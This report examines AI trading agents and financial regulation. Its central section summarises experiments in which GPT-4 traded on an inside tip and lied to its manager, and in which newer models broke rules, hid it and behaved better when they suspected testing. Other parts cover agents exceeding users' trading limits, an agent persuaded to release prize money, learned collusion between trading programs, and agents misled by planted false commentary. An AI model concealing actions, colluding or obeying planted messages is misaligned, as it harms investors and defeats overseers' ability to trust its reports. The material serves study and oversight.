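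Two of the findings bear on how users should set limits. Agents required to state how far the price could fall before liquidation were no more careful than the others. Their positions were the same size, and 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others'. And when a user's written strategy conflicted with the slider for how often to trade, the agents often followed the text and traded far more than the slider allowed, so a limit that a language model only reads is much weaker than one that other software enforces.

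### Theft and persuasion

Agents with wallets have also lost money in ways other than bad trades. HeadTopics' *GPT-5 และ Gemini พ่ายแพ้ในการแข่งขัน Alpha Arena ของ Nof1 บน Hyperliquid*, a summary of an article on a Thai crypto site, mentions that someone tricked Freysa, an AI agent guarding prize money, into paying out $47,000. Freysa was a game in which players paid to try to persuade the agent to release the money, so the loss was the aim of the game. Still, it shows that a clever enough message can get an agent to break a written order never to release money.

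In March 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard that controlled AIXBT, a bot with its own crypto wallet, and sent out about $100,000 in ether. The dashboard gave control of the wallet, so the attacker did not need to deceive the model, and better judgement by the AI would not have helped. A cap on transfers or a list of approved recipients might have helped.

### Connecting an assistant to a brokerage account

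Ordinary customers can now give an AI assistant access to their existing accounts. In June 2026 Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The German broker Scalable Capital later opened its platform to the main AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

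The newspaper describes Scalable's service as portfolio analysis and "trade initiation". That phrase could mean that the assistant prepares an order for the customer to confirm, or that it sends the order itself, and the difference decides whether the customer has any chance to stop a mistake. It names four limits that are becoming standard across such services, and the losses above give some idea of what each is worth:

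| Limit | What it would prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | One huge mistaken order | 1,418 small trades in two weeks |
| No withdrawals | Theft like AIXBT's | Bad trades inside the account |
| No leveraged trades | Forced liquidation | Slow losses on shares or coins bought outright |
| Approval before selling long-term holdings | An agent that misreads an instruction and sells the pension | Anything it does with the remaining cash |

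A cap on the number of trades or on the total loss would cover much of what these miss. Having a person confirm every trade would work for an agent like Gemini in the first season, which made 14 trades a day. At Qwen's later pace of about 100 a day, most people would soon approve trades without reading them.

In a self-directed account, where the customer decides what to buy, the customer by default bears any remaining market losses. An agent's bad trade within its limits would ordinarily count as the customer's own, because the customer gave the agent access to the account. The customer has a better claim if the broker's software let through an order that the limits should have blocked.

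### FINRA's warnings, and an agent the broker did not supply

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, warned about agents in its 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report. According to The News International, FINRA said that agents may act beyond what the user intended or authorised, that their many steps of reasoning are hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialised financial tasks. FINRA also mentioned herding, the risk that many agents trained on the same information trade the same way at once.

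The newspaper's example of an instruction, "reduce your exposure in case of a dramatic increase in volatility", illustrates the worry about authority. The agent has to decide how large an increase is dramatic, how much to sell and which holdings to sell first. An older robo-adviser doesn't make these decisions because it keeps a portfolio close to a fixed mix of funds.

FINRA's main protections for customers apply only partly when customers use their own AI agents. Its suitability rule, Rule 2111, requires a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe that an investment it recommends suits the customer. For retail customers, a stricter SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, has largely replaced it since 2020. Both rules apply only when the broker makes a recommendation. For example, a retired customer might tell an assistant to make her savings grow faster, and it might buy funds that triple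 the market's daily moves. A human broker who suggested those funds would have to justify the advice, but a broker that only carries out the assistant's order has made no recommendation.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its own business and the people who work for it. A customer's chatbot does not work for the broker, and the company that built it is usually not a FINRA member. But if the broker supplies the chatbot or uses it to steer customers towards particular trades, the chatbot's suggestions could count as the broker's recommendations.

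FINRA's rules do not apply to Scalable's customers in Germany, and they generally do not cover ordinary crypto trades at Coinbase. EU law requires brokers to check whether customers who trade complex products on their own understand the risks, but the check covers the customer's knowledge, and the customer may not be the one choosing the trades.

The Market Access Rule, which Knight Capital broke, applies whether a person or a program chose the order, but its checks exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. An agent that spent a customer's savings on poor investments would pass all of these checks if it paid in cash and kept its orders to an ordinary size.

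## What AI trading agents have done in experiments: concealment, collusion and herding

An order can pass every pre-trade control and still be illegal because of the reason for it. The standard example is insider trading, or trading on important information that the public does not have. In November 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 traded on an inside tip and hid this from its manager.

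### A tip about a merger

GPT-4 played a stock trader at an invented firm. The researchers put it under pressure by sending messages about the firm's poor results and making its search for promising trades fail. A colleague then tipped it off about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. It could write out its reasoning in private notes before acting.

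In most runs GPT-4 made the trade. It then left the tip out of its report to the manager and attributed the purchase to public information. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it usually said no.

The researchers then changed one condition at a time. GPT-4 used the tip less often when they reduced the pressure or forbade insider trading in its instructions. It still sometimes used the tip despite the ban, and also when they took away its private notes.

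The experiment showed that a model trained to be honest could deceive its user without anyone asking it to. The researchers wrote a story in which nearly everything pushed the model towards the trade, so the result is a poor guide to how often a trading agent would deceive its user at work. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how current models would act.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported tests of two newer models, o3 and o4-mini, in scenarios that went well beyond trading. Both models sometimes broke a rule and hid it. OpenAI then trained them to reason about a written set of rules against concealment before acting. After the training they broke rules and hid it far less often, but still did so sometimes. The trained models also remarked more often that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better when they thought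 so, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to a real trading account.

An employer who relied on GPT-4's own reports would have missed the tip, but a log of the messages GPT-4 received would have shown it. Such a log is easier to keep for an AI agent than for a human trader, who can hear about a merger in an unrecorded conversation.

### Why two programs might hold back

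Two trading programs can also take money from other investors without making any statement, so unlike concealment, this leaves no false statement for someone to find. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) showed this in a simulated market.

In their basic set-up, two programs are given the exact value of an asset, and each decides how much to buy or sell. A noise trader places random orders. A market maker sees only the total of all three traders' orders and sets the price accordingly. Other investors ignore news about the asset and buy more of it when its price is lower. The programs trade a new asset each period.

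Suppose an asset that is usually worth $100 is worth $112 this time, and every 100 shares of buying raise the price by $1. If the noise trader does nothing, the theory behind the simulation gives these results:

| What the programs do | Price | Profit of each program |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete and buy 400 shares | $108 | $1,600 |
| Both hold back and buy 300 shares | $106 | $1,800 |
| One buys 300, the other cheats and buys 450 | $107.50 | $1,350 and $2,025 |

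Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by cheating, so restraint lasts only if cheating has a cost. A program that cheats gains $225 once. If the other program responds by competing, the cheater earns $200 less in every round until both hold back again, so after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained.

This restraint costs other investors money. Anyone who sells at $106 receives $6 less than the asset's $112 value, and the price becomes a less accurate measure of that value.

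The programs learned this strategy themselves; nobody wrote it into them. They used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation, defined by the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. With 10 possible values for each asset, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, that makes 46,500 estimates.

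After each trade, the program adjusted one of these estimates. It kept 99% of the old figure and took 1% from a new figure, which was the profit it had just made plus 95% of its highest estimate for the situation it was now in. At first it chose its orders at random, and later it almost always chose the order with the highest estimate.

### Two routes to the same profit

The first route depends on informative prices. If there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, a program can tell fairly well from the last price whether the other program held back.

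Early on, the programs learn to place large orders because these do well against a rival that is still ordering at random. Once both place large orders, profits shrink, and the programs lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through occasional random trials, they then learn that small orders earn more after a moderate price move, because the other program is likely to place a small order too. After a large price move, both return to large orders. This works as a punishment, even though neither program has information that a rival exists.

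With heavy random trading, the price reveals too little for this to work. The programs still hold back, but because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose a large order would earn $10 on average and a small one $9. If bad luck pushes the estimate for the large order down to $8, the program switches to the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck pushes the estimate up to $12, the program keeps placing large orders until the estimate falls back to $10.

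Only mistakes caused by bad luck last, because a program stops using an order size that did badly and so never corrects its estimate. Random trading affects the profits from large orders more than those from small ones, so the programs are most likely to abandon large orders. Both programs make this mistake, and each profits from the other's. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the first route collusion through "artificial intelligence".

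| | Punishment triggered by prices | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little random trading and many investors who ignore news | Much random trading, or few investors who ignore news |
| Effect of more random trading | Weakens it | Strengthens it |
| Effect of caring more about future profits | Strengthens it | Almost none |
| Effect of adding more informed programs | Weakens it | Weakens it |
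| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news | Noise traders |

The last row comes from *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, a Wharton interview with two of the authors. That row matters to regulators because a measure that protects one group of investors may do little for the other.

### A law that looks for an agreement

American antitrust law covers collusion in financial markets, but enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, and the two firms' messages would contain neither. In the first case, an investigator might find the punishment in the programs' estimates, which would favour large orders after every large price move. The second case involves no threat, and each owner could truthfully say that its program was making a mistake and would have earned more by trading more.

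Other laws may not help much either. The spoofing ban used to prosecute Navinder Sarao would not apply, because every order in the simulation was genuine.

Brown (2025) asked in the opinion article *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He has a point about the learning bias, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge might not count as collusion in the terminology of an earlier study of pricing programs. They define collusion by its results, which are that the programs earn more than they would by competing and that each could gain in the short run by deviating.

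Brown's objection is a good reason not to punish the programs' owners as if they had conspired, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called. Itay Goldstein suggests in the Wharton interview that regulators could address the conditions that make the result more likely, such as a few firms controlling the technology or the data, or many firms using similar algorithms.

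### Could it happen outside the simulation?

Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times. A run ended only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, a run would last between nearly eight months and about 1,600 years, so no firm could let a program learn this way with real money.

According to the paper, hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets instead. A program trained only in its owner's simulator has never traded against the rival's program and may not have learned to punish it, which weakens the case for the first route. The learning bias is more worrying here because each program could develop it on its own.

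In a March 2025 draft, Dou and colleagues described their work as a qualitative proof of concept and said that all the programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. They argued that a trader would be unlikely to switch to a better algorithm, because rivals would do the same and the extra profit would disappear. This argument is hard to accept, because trading firms have spent decades competing to build faster and better programs. Dou and colleagues were still revising the paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025.

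The simulated traders were not language models, which start with knowledge from their training and do not need millions of trials. Some evidence suggests that language models can reach a similar result. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank, cites a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which language models that repeatedly competed on price learned to collude. That study concerned product pricing, and traders in a financial market get much noisier information about their rivals.

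### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding can mean that traders copy each other or that they react alike to the same information. Hansen and Lee (2025) tested copying in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an experiment published by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino in 2009, in which 32 professionals from London financial institutions traded an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro.

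The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds. Eight traders act in turn. Each knows what the earlier traders did and gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. A market maker raises the price after someone buys and lowers it after someone sells.

In the first version, everyone knows that all the traders have signals. The price starts at 50, and one purchase takes it to 70. If the next trader gets a bad signal, it cancels the good signal that the first buyer presumably had, so the asset is worth 50 to this trader, who should sell at 70. Copying earlier traders is never profitable, because the price already reflects what they knew.

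In the second version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has news, so the price moves slowly and is about 58 after two purchases. A trader with a signal knows that there is news and that the two buyers probably had good signals. Even with a bad signal, this trader should value the asset at about 69, so the profitable choice is to copy them and buy.

Before each trade, every participant said what they would do with either signal:

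| Decision | Professionals, first version | Models, first version | Professionals, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news and sell on bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Act on one signal and stay out on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Make the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stay out whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |

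Hansen and Lee take this as a sign that markets with more AI advice might have fewer price bubbles. The models never followed the crowd. In the first version, whenever they made the same trade regardless of the signal, they traded against the crowd.

The averages combine very different results from individual models, though. In the first version, Llama 3 acted on its signal in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals.

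The models also ignored the crowd for a poor reason. In most of their written explanations, they considered only their own signal and not what earlier trades revealed. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, which would have been right if nobody had traded before. But the low price meant that others had received bad news too, and combined with the agent's own signal, that made the asset worth about 7.

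In the second version, following others would have been the better choice in 37% of decisions, but the same habit made the models miss every one of these chances to profit. Hansen and Lee then told the models when following the crowd would be profitable. The models did so in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 lire, the experiment's play money. A financial firm would probably try to tune its models for profit in much the same way, so the reluctance to herd may not persist in commercial use.

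Another test changed the colours of the signals. The results barely changed when green meant good news and red meant bad. When the colours were reversed, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, even though the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 bought more often regardless of its signal, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Chinese price screens use the reversed colours, showing gains in red and losses in green.

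By contrast, changing the value of the play money from nothing to £1 million per lira made no real difference. People usually try harder when more money is at stake, so experiments that rely on paying human traders may not work the same way with models.

### When every trader reads the same commentary

The agents that crowded into one token in the DX Terminal Pro tournament watched the same market and ran on similar models, so they may have bought together without copying anyone.

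In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of herding by giving seven language models 64 invented trading situations. The situations varied in the recent price trend, the volatility, the analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The researchers removed the part of each model's order that was a sensible response to the gap, then compared what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models.

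The remaining parts were more alike when the two models scored higher on general tests of ability. Having the same developer had no significant effect on how alike they were, so a firm that bought models from several suppliers would not necessarily get independent outputs.

Correlation between models limits how much averaging reduces variance. If σ² is the variance of the remaining part of one model's order, ρ the average correlation between models, and N the number of models, the variance of the average is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging ten such models would cut the variance only to about 0.011. Averaging ten unrelated models would cut it to 0.002.

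The link with ability is less certain than it appears from the reported statistics. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Some models also rank very differently on the two measures of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, for example, ranks third of the eight models listed in the paper on one measure and seventh on the other.

Ross and colleagues then built a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models, and the others were programs that traded at random. The language models in each market came from the same family, and each received an estimate of the asset's true value.

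The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. When all the traders were language models, the average error was 1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lower a model's error, the lower it scored on both measures of ability. The paper's explanation is that Gemini placed the largest orders for a given gap and Sonnet the smallest.

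In the last experiment, every trader received eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the estimate is 120, which is correct, and the price is 100. An agent that believes the comments puts the value at 96 or less and sells when it should buy.

When every trader was a language model, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of a market of only random traders. Gemini traded in the right direction 68% of the time, Haiku 54% and Sonnet 42%. When the comments were harmless and mixed in tone, all three traded in the right direction every time.

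The agents' obedience probably explains part of this result. The comments all told them to trade on the lower figure, and continued to do so through all 100 rounds without a correction, whereas some people usually dispute a real rumour. The danger is still plausible, because many investors who ask a few popular assistants about the same share could receive answers that draw on the same false article.

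The title's claim that better models can create riskier markets goes beyond what any one of these experiments tested. In the first, more capable models resembled each other more, and in the last, a shared falsehood misled whole groups of models. No experiment replaced a varied group of weaker models with a uniform group of more capable ones and measured the damage. The most capable model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which might recognize such falsehoods more easily or might resemble each other even more.

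These findings are consistent with those of Hansen and Lee. Hansen and Lee's traders each had a private signal, so ignoring the crowd meant relying on independent information. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the traders shared their information, so an agent that ignored the others' orders would still have sold along with them.

### A run on a fund

The European Central Bank paper studies investors who have to guess what others will do. Suppose ten people each have $100 in a fund, and the fund gets only 80 cents on the dollar if it sells its assets early. If five people withdraw $100 each, the fund must sell $625 of assets to pay them, which leaves $75 for each of the others. If nobody withdraws, the assets grow by 10% and everyone gets $110. Each investor therefore does best by doing what the others do.

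Anand and colleagues used a game of this kind to compare Q-learning programs with language models. As theory predicts, all the investors of both kinds withdrew when the fund's investments were weak and stayed when they were strong. At intermediate strengths, theory allows either outcome. The Q-learning programs settled on a common rule of withdrawing below a certain strength and staying above it. The language models had identical prompts but formed different beliefs about what the others would do, so some withdrew and some stayed.

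The researchers then added a small risk that the fund's investment would fail, while keeping the average return the same. This should not affect an investor who cares only about the average, and it had little effect on the language models. But the Q-learning programs began to withdraw even from strong funds. After a few bad losses they stopped leaving their money in, so they rarely learned that doing so was usually profitable.

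The same flaw made the trading programs in the study by Dou and colleagues stop placing large orders. In that market it raised the programs' profits at the expense of other investors, while here it caused a run that hurt the programs themselves.

When each investor received a slightly different private signal about the fund's strength, the language models' decisions about when to withdraw became much more alike, because the signals helped them form similar predictions about what the others would do. The Q-learning programs' decisions varied more, and some programs kept withdrawing when it would have been better for all the investors to stay.

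Two differences in design probably explain much of why language models disagreed in this game but acted alike in the study by Ross and colleagues. The models in that study's trading situations had to judge an asset rather than each other's intentions. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model before comparing the models, which removes much of the random variation between copies of the same model.

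### What a simulated market can and cannot settle

Researchers who use a simulation can repeat the same day with one thing changed, which those who studied the 2010 flash crash could not do. They also know the asset's true value, which no one knows in a real market. This makes simulations good at showing that something can happen and how. Dou and colleagues could tell punishment from a learning bias because they varied the amount of random trading and saw the results move in opposite directions.

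Estimating how likely any of this is in real markets is much harder. The results depend on the researchers' choices, such as how many traders there are, how far an order moves the price, and whether any trader can spot a mistake and profit from correcting it. A hedge fund would normally buy a $120 asset if it saw other investors selling it for $100, but the market with the false comments contained no such fund.

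Results from prompted agents may also depend partly on how the prompt is worded. Wang, Cao and Wei (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Utilities*, propose a simulator in which a language model interprets the news once for each type of investor, and ordinary formulas turn that interpretation into orders that suit each investor's cash and preferences. They report that changing an investor's settings had steadier effects in this simulator than with agents that took their character from a prompt. If so, prompting an agent to be more cautious does not reliably make it more cautious.

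Because the simulator makes all investors of one type interpret the news identically, researchers studying herding cannot use it to learn whether real investors would do the same.

The training data of language models may also have included descriptions of the classic experiments, just as a backtested model's training data may include which shares went up. Anand and colleagues argue that their models were not simply reproducing the known solution, because their choices differed from it in the middle range.

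The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is running Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The banks want to learn how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to limits over time, and under what conditions they make similar decisions. The project page, last updated on 4 June 2026, listed the work as ongoing and gave no results.

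The danger that Ross and colleagues describe depends on how much money follows the advice of similar models. Simulations have to assume that amount, and evidence of the actual figure is missing. Trading records would be the natural place to look, but the Consolidated Audit Trail, for example, links American share orders to customers, not to any AI model that may have chosen them.

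## Who answers for an AI agent: how financial supervisors have responded

Supervisors already have to decide who is responsible when an AI agent causes a loss, and whether rules written for employees and trading algorithms are enough, even though trading records do not yet show which AI model chose an order. In Britain, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said on 30 June 2026 that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". But in July a review for the FCA concluded that the overall framework "remains sound".

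### The case for the existing rules

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review chaired by the departing FCA official Sheldon Mills, argues that Britain's rules can cope with new business models because they focus on outcomes. The review received 140 written submissions. Firms wanted to know how the rules apply to AI, but none asked for a change to the Senior Managers Regime, the main means of holding individuals responsible.

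The regime began with banks in 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can fine the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A case from before AI agents suggests how a supervisor could hold a bank manager responsible for one. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the supplier was ready. The PRA did not need to show that he had written faulty code. A manager whose bank runs an agent on another company's model is in much the same position.

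A reasonable step is harder to define when nobody can fully predict what the system will do. Mills accepts that firms and regulators still have to work out how the regime operates as AI becomes more autonomous. No firm asked for a change, but this is weak evidence that the regime protects customers, since firms rarely ask for more liability.

The FCA's leaders have taken a similar position. Legal 500 reports that the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the FCA's existing powers. Six days later Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said senior managers were personally responsible for AI systems and warned firms against adding governance after deployment.

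Jonathan Hall's Bank of England speech of November 2026 supports this position on responsibility, describing delegation to a program with different aims as an old problem. But Hall also warned that trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

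Hall's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024) examined how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. Milliken (2024), in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, quotes his concern that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". Hall wanted firms to avoid any strategy that profits from amplifying shocks. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the MNI reporter Les Commons, reports that Hall told MPs in October 2025 that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, and that it would raise any concerns with the firms first and then with regulators.

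### The case that the rules do not fit

In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does. She thinks supervisors have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what firms' models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She has suggested that markets might need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

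Her speech followed a dispute with Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this description in April, citing its scenario analysis and simulations. In the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden listed the four things the Bank's Financial Policy Committee watches: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, dependence on AI suppliers, and cyber threats.

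CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interpreted Breeden's June speech as a call for bespoke regulation after years of insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden said, more cautiously, that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed".

In the United States, CFTC chair Michael Selig said in May 2026 that his agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other firms it oversees, according to *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026).

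The British positions are closer than the quotations suggest. Mills thinks the most significant change for the FCA to monitor is across the whole system, where many firms may rely on the same models. Breeden did not propose releasing managers from their duties. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether controls designed for algorithms and employees work on an agent, and the answer depends on the control.

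### Testing a program that chooses its own steps

A firm can test an execution algorithm on falling prices, heavy volume and missing data, and expect it to apply the same rules to those conditions in live trading. An agent with an open-ended goal may pursue it differently each time, so a test shows only how often it went wrong in a sample of attempts.

Suppose an agent completes a number of test tasks without a serious mistake. A standard statistical shortcut gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, as about three divided by the number of tests. If the agent then handles 1,000 tasks a day, the results are as follows:

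| Tests without a serious mistake | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible mistakes at 1,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But the calculation assumes that real tasks resemble the test tasks, and Breeden cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests. A fraudster who writes messages to mislead the agent will also look for cases that nobody tested.

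The European and British rules on algorithmic trading already cover part of this problem, because they require a cautious release and automatic checks on each order, which work however the program chose the order. The requirement to retest after a substantial change is harder to apply, because the supplier may replace the model while the firm's own code stays the same. A firm can insist on a fixed version, but it then goes without the supplier's improvements until it has retested.

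Firms have never tested human traders against every situation either. They set limits for traders, monitor their activity and investigate odd results. Those controls may suit an AI agent better than the controls designed for algorithms, which is a good reason to take Hall's comparison seriously.

The comparison is weaker when there are many agents, because a hundred copies of one model may share a blind spot, which a hundred traders rarely do. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* gives the example of a weakness in widely used models that leads many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Each firm could contribute to this problem even with sensible controls.

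### Small payments that add up

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices of up to $20,000 without approval. A fraudster persuades the agent to settle a false bill for $1 million in 50 instalments, each within the limit.

A cap of $100,000 a day would stop the agent after five payments, giving a person time to notice. Daily limits have long been common at banks, and the US Market Access Rule requires brokers to cap total exposure as well as check individual orders. A company that gives an agent only a per-payment limit has left out a control it could have used.

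If the company has accounts at ten banks, each with a $100,000 daily limit, the agent can send the whole $1 million in a day. No bank sees the total, so the company's software has to add up the payments. The same problem arises for a shopper whose agent uses several cards.

In some sequences of actions, the harmful step comes before any money moves. An agent might change a supplier's bank details, mark the new details as checked, and then pay an invoice. Companies normally give these jobs to different employees so that one dishonest or mistaken person cannot do all three. If one agent does all three, the company loses this protection. Splitting the jobs among three agents that run on the same model may restore little of it, because all three could accept the same forged letter as genuine.

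Bank of England staff, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Bank Underground, proposed some wider limits in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025). Their ideas include requiring registration of wallets that agents control, capping the number or value of agents' transactions, restricting what the money can buy, and creating a procedure for reporting unusual transactions. Agents would face tighter rules than people, who would keep their present freedom over their own finances.

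The post also suggests that cutting an agent off from networks such as Visa and SWIFT could act as a kill switch. This would be effective against an agent that buys from ordinary companies, but less so against one that holds crypto in its own wallet, where no payment firm has to approve each transfer. The issuers of some stablecoins can freeze their tokens, but someone first has to work out which wallet belongs to the agent. Registration would help mainly when owners are honest.

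### Approval at machine speed

Mills describes five roles for a person who works with AI. Applied to someone's savings, they might look like this:

| Role | What the saver does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds an account and moves the money | Answers questions |
| Collaborator | Plans the move and shares the work | Plans and carries out some steps |
| Consultant | Chooses from the options | Compares accounts and recommends one |
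| Approver | Authorises the transfer | Prepares it |
| Observer | Checks the results and changes the limits | Moves money whenever a better rate appears |

Only the saver in the last row has no decision to make before money moves. Mills thinks that few parts of financial services will become fully autonomous, and that full autonomy seems unlikely to suit current rules or public opinion.

Having an employee check every transaction, as in the fourth row, becomes impractical at high volumes. If an agent prepared 2,000 transactions a day and an employee spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would take almost 17 hours a day.

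Securities regulators long ago gave up on having each algorithmic order approved, and rely instead on limits, monitoring and kill switches. Breeden's point about human approval is therefore a stronger objection to payment rules than to securities rules, because many payment rules still expect a customer to approve a particular amount for a particular payee.

A kill switch works best on a program that leaves nothing unfinished except a list of orders. Suppose a saver asks an agent to move her pension from one fund to another. If someone stops the agent after it has sold the first fund but before it has bought the second, her pension stays in cash while prices move. European rules require algorithmic traders to plan how they will manage their open orders and positions after a shutdown. An agent that has also signed a contract or instructed another company's agent leaves more for a person to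 sort out, and those rules do not address such cases.

### Whose agent is it?

A bank handling a disputed payment needs to know which system started it, for whom, and with what authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed these questions in November and found that liability and compensation were also unresolved. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports a similar concern from Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who said on 16 November 2026 that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent to act in her account.

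Investment firms in Britain and the EU must report which person or algorithm made an investment decision and which one carried it out. Companies that use open banking, the British and EU system for connecting outside services to a bank account, need a licence and identify themselves with digital certificates. An agent that logs in with the customer's password bypasses these requirements, because the bank's software treats it as the customer.

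Business Quarter notes that some financial institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to customers' accounts. They have reason to be careful because they must refund unauthorised payments. But they also gain if customers cannot easily use a rival's agent to compare rates, so regulators should look closely at which restrictions are really for security.

Several payment companies now speak of "know your agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers. Identifying the agent is not enough if it passes work to other agents. Suppose a woman lets her assistant spend £600 on a weekend away by Friday. The assistant authorises a travel company's agent to spend £400 on the hotel, and that agent instructs a third one to pay. The woman's bank deals only with the third agent, so to check the payment it needs a record of each step. No step may grant more money or a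 later deadline than the one before it. If one company in the chain keeps no record, the bank cannot tell whether the payment was within her limits.

According to Legal 500, the FCA has said it will work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agentic finance that covers an agent's identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In July, Mills recommended work on the same foundations. Shared records would be more useful than any one bank's checks, because the links that go missing are likely to be those between companies.

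### What a fine can and cannot do

A human trader who breaks the rules may lose a bonus, a job or, in serious cases, liberty, but an AI agent has none of these to lose. The same was true of Knight Capital's order router, and the SEC fined the firm, so agents do not create a new gap in enforcement. However, firms that use agents in place of employees lose one way of managing conduct. They can instead restrict an agent's access, replay its decisions and replace it, all of which are difficult to do to a person. Owners who would pay the fine have a reason to use these controls.

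Some offences, such as spoofing under American futures law, depend on what the offender meant to do. Suppose an agent told to maximise profit discovers that placing and cancelling large orders moves the price in its favour. Its owner did not ask for this and may not know. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, though the CFTC can charge firms registered with it for failing to supervise their business. British and EU regulators can more easily act against the trading itself, because their civil rules on market manipulation mainly concern the orders' misleading effect.

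Financial regulators have less reach over the company that built the model, because they generally supervise the firm that offers a financial service, not the makers of its tools. Mills found that accountability becomes harder to trace as firms depend more on model suppliers and outside agents. Investigations and lawsuits also followed in 2026 after AI agents entered outside computer systems, and their outcomes may help settle how much developers have to answer for.

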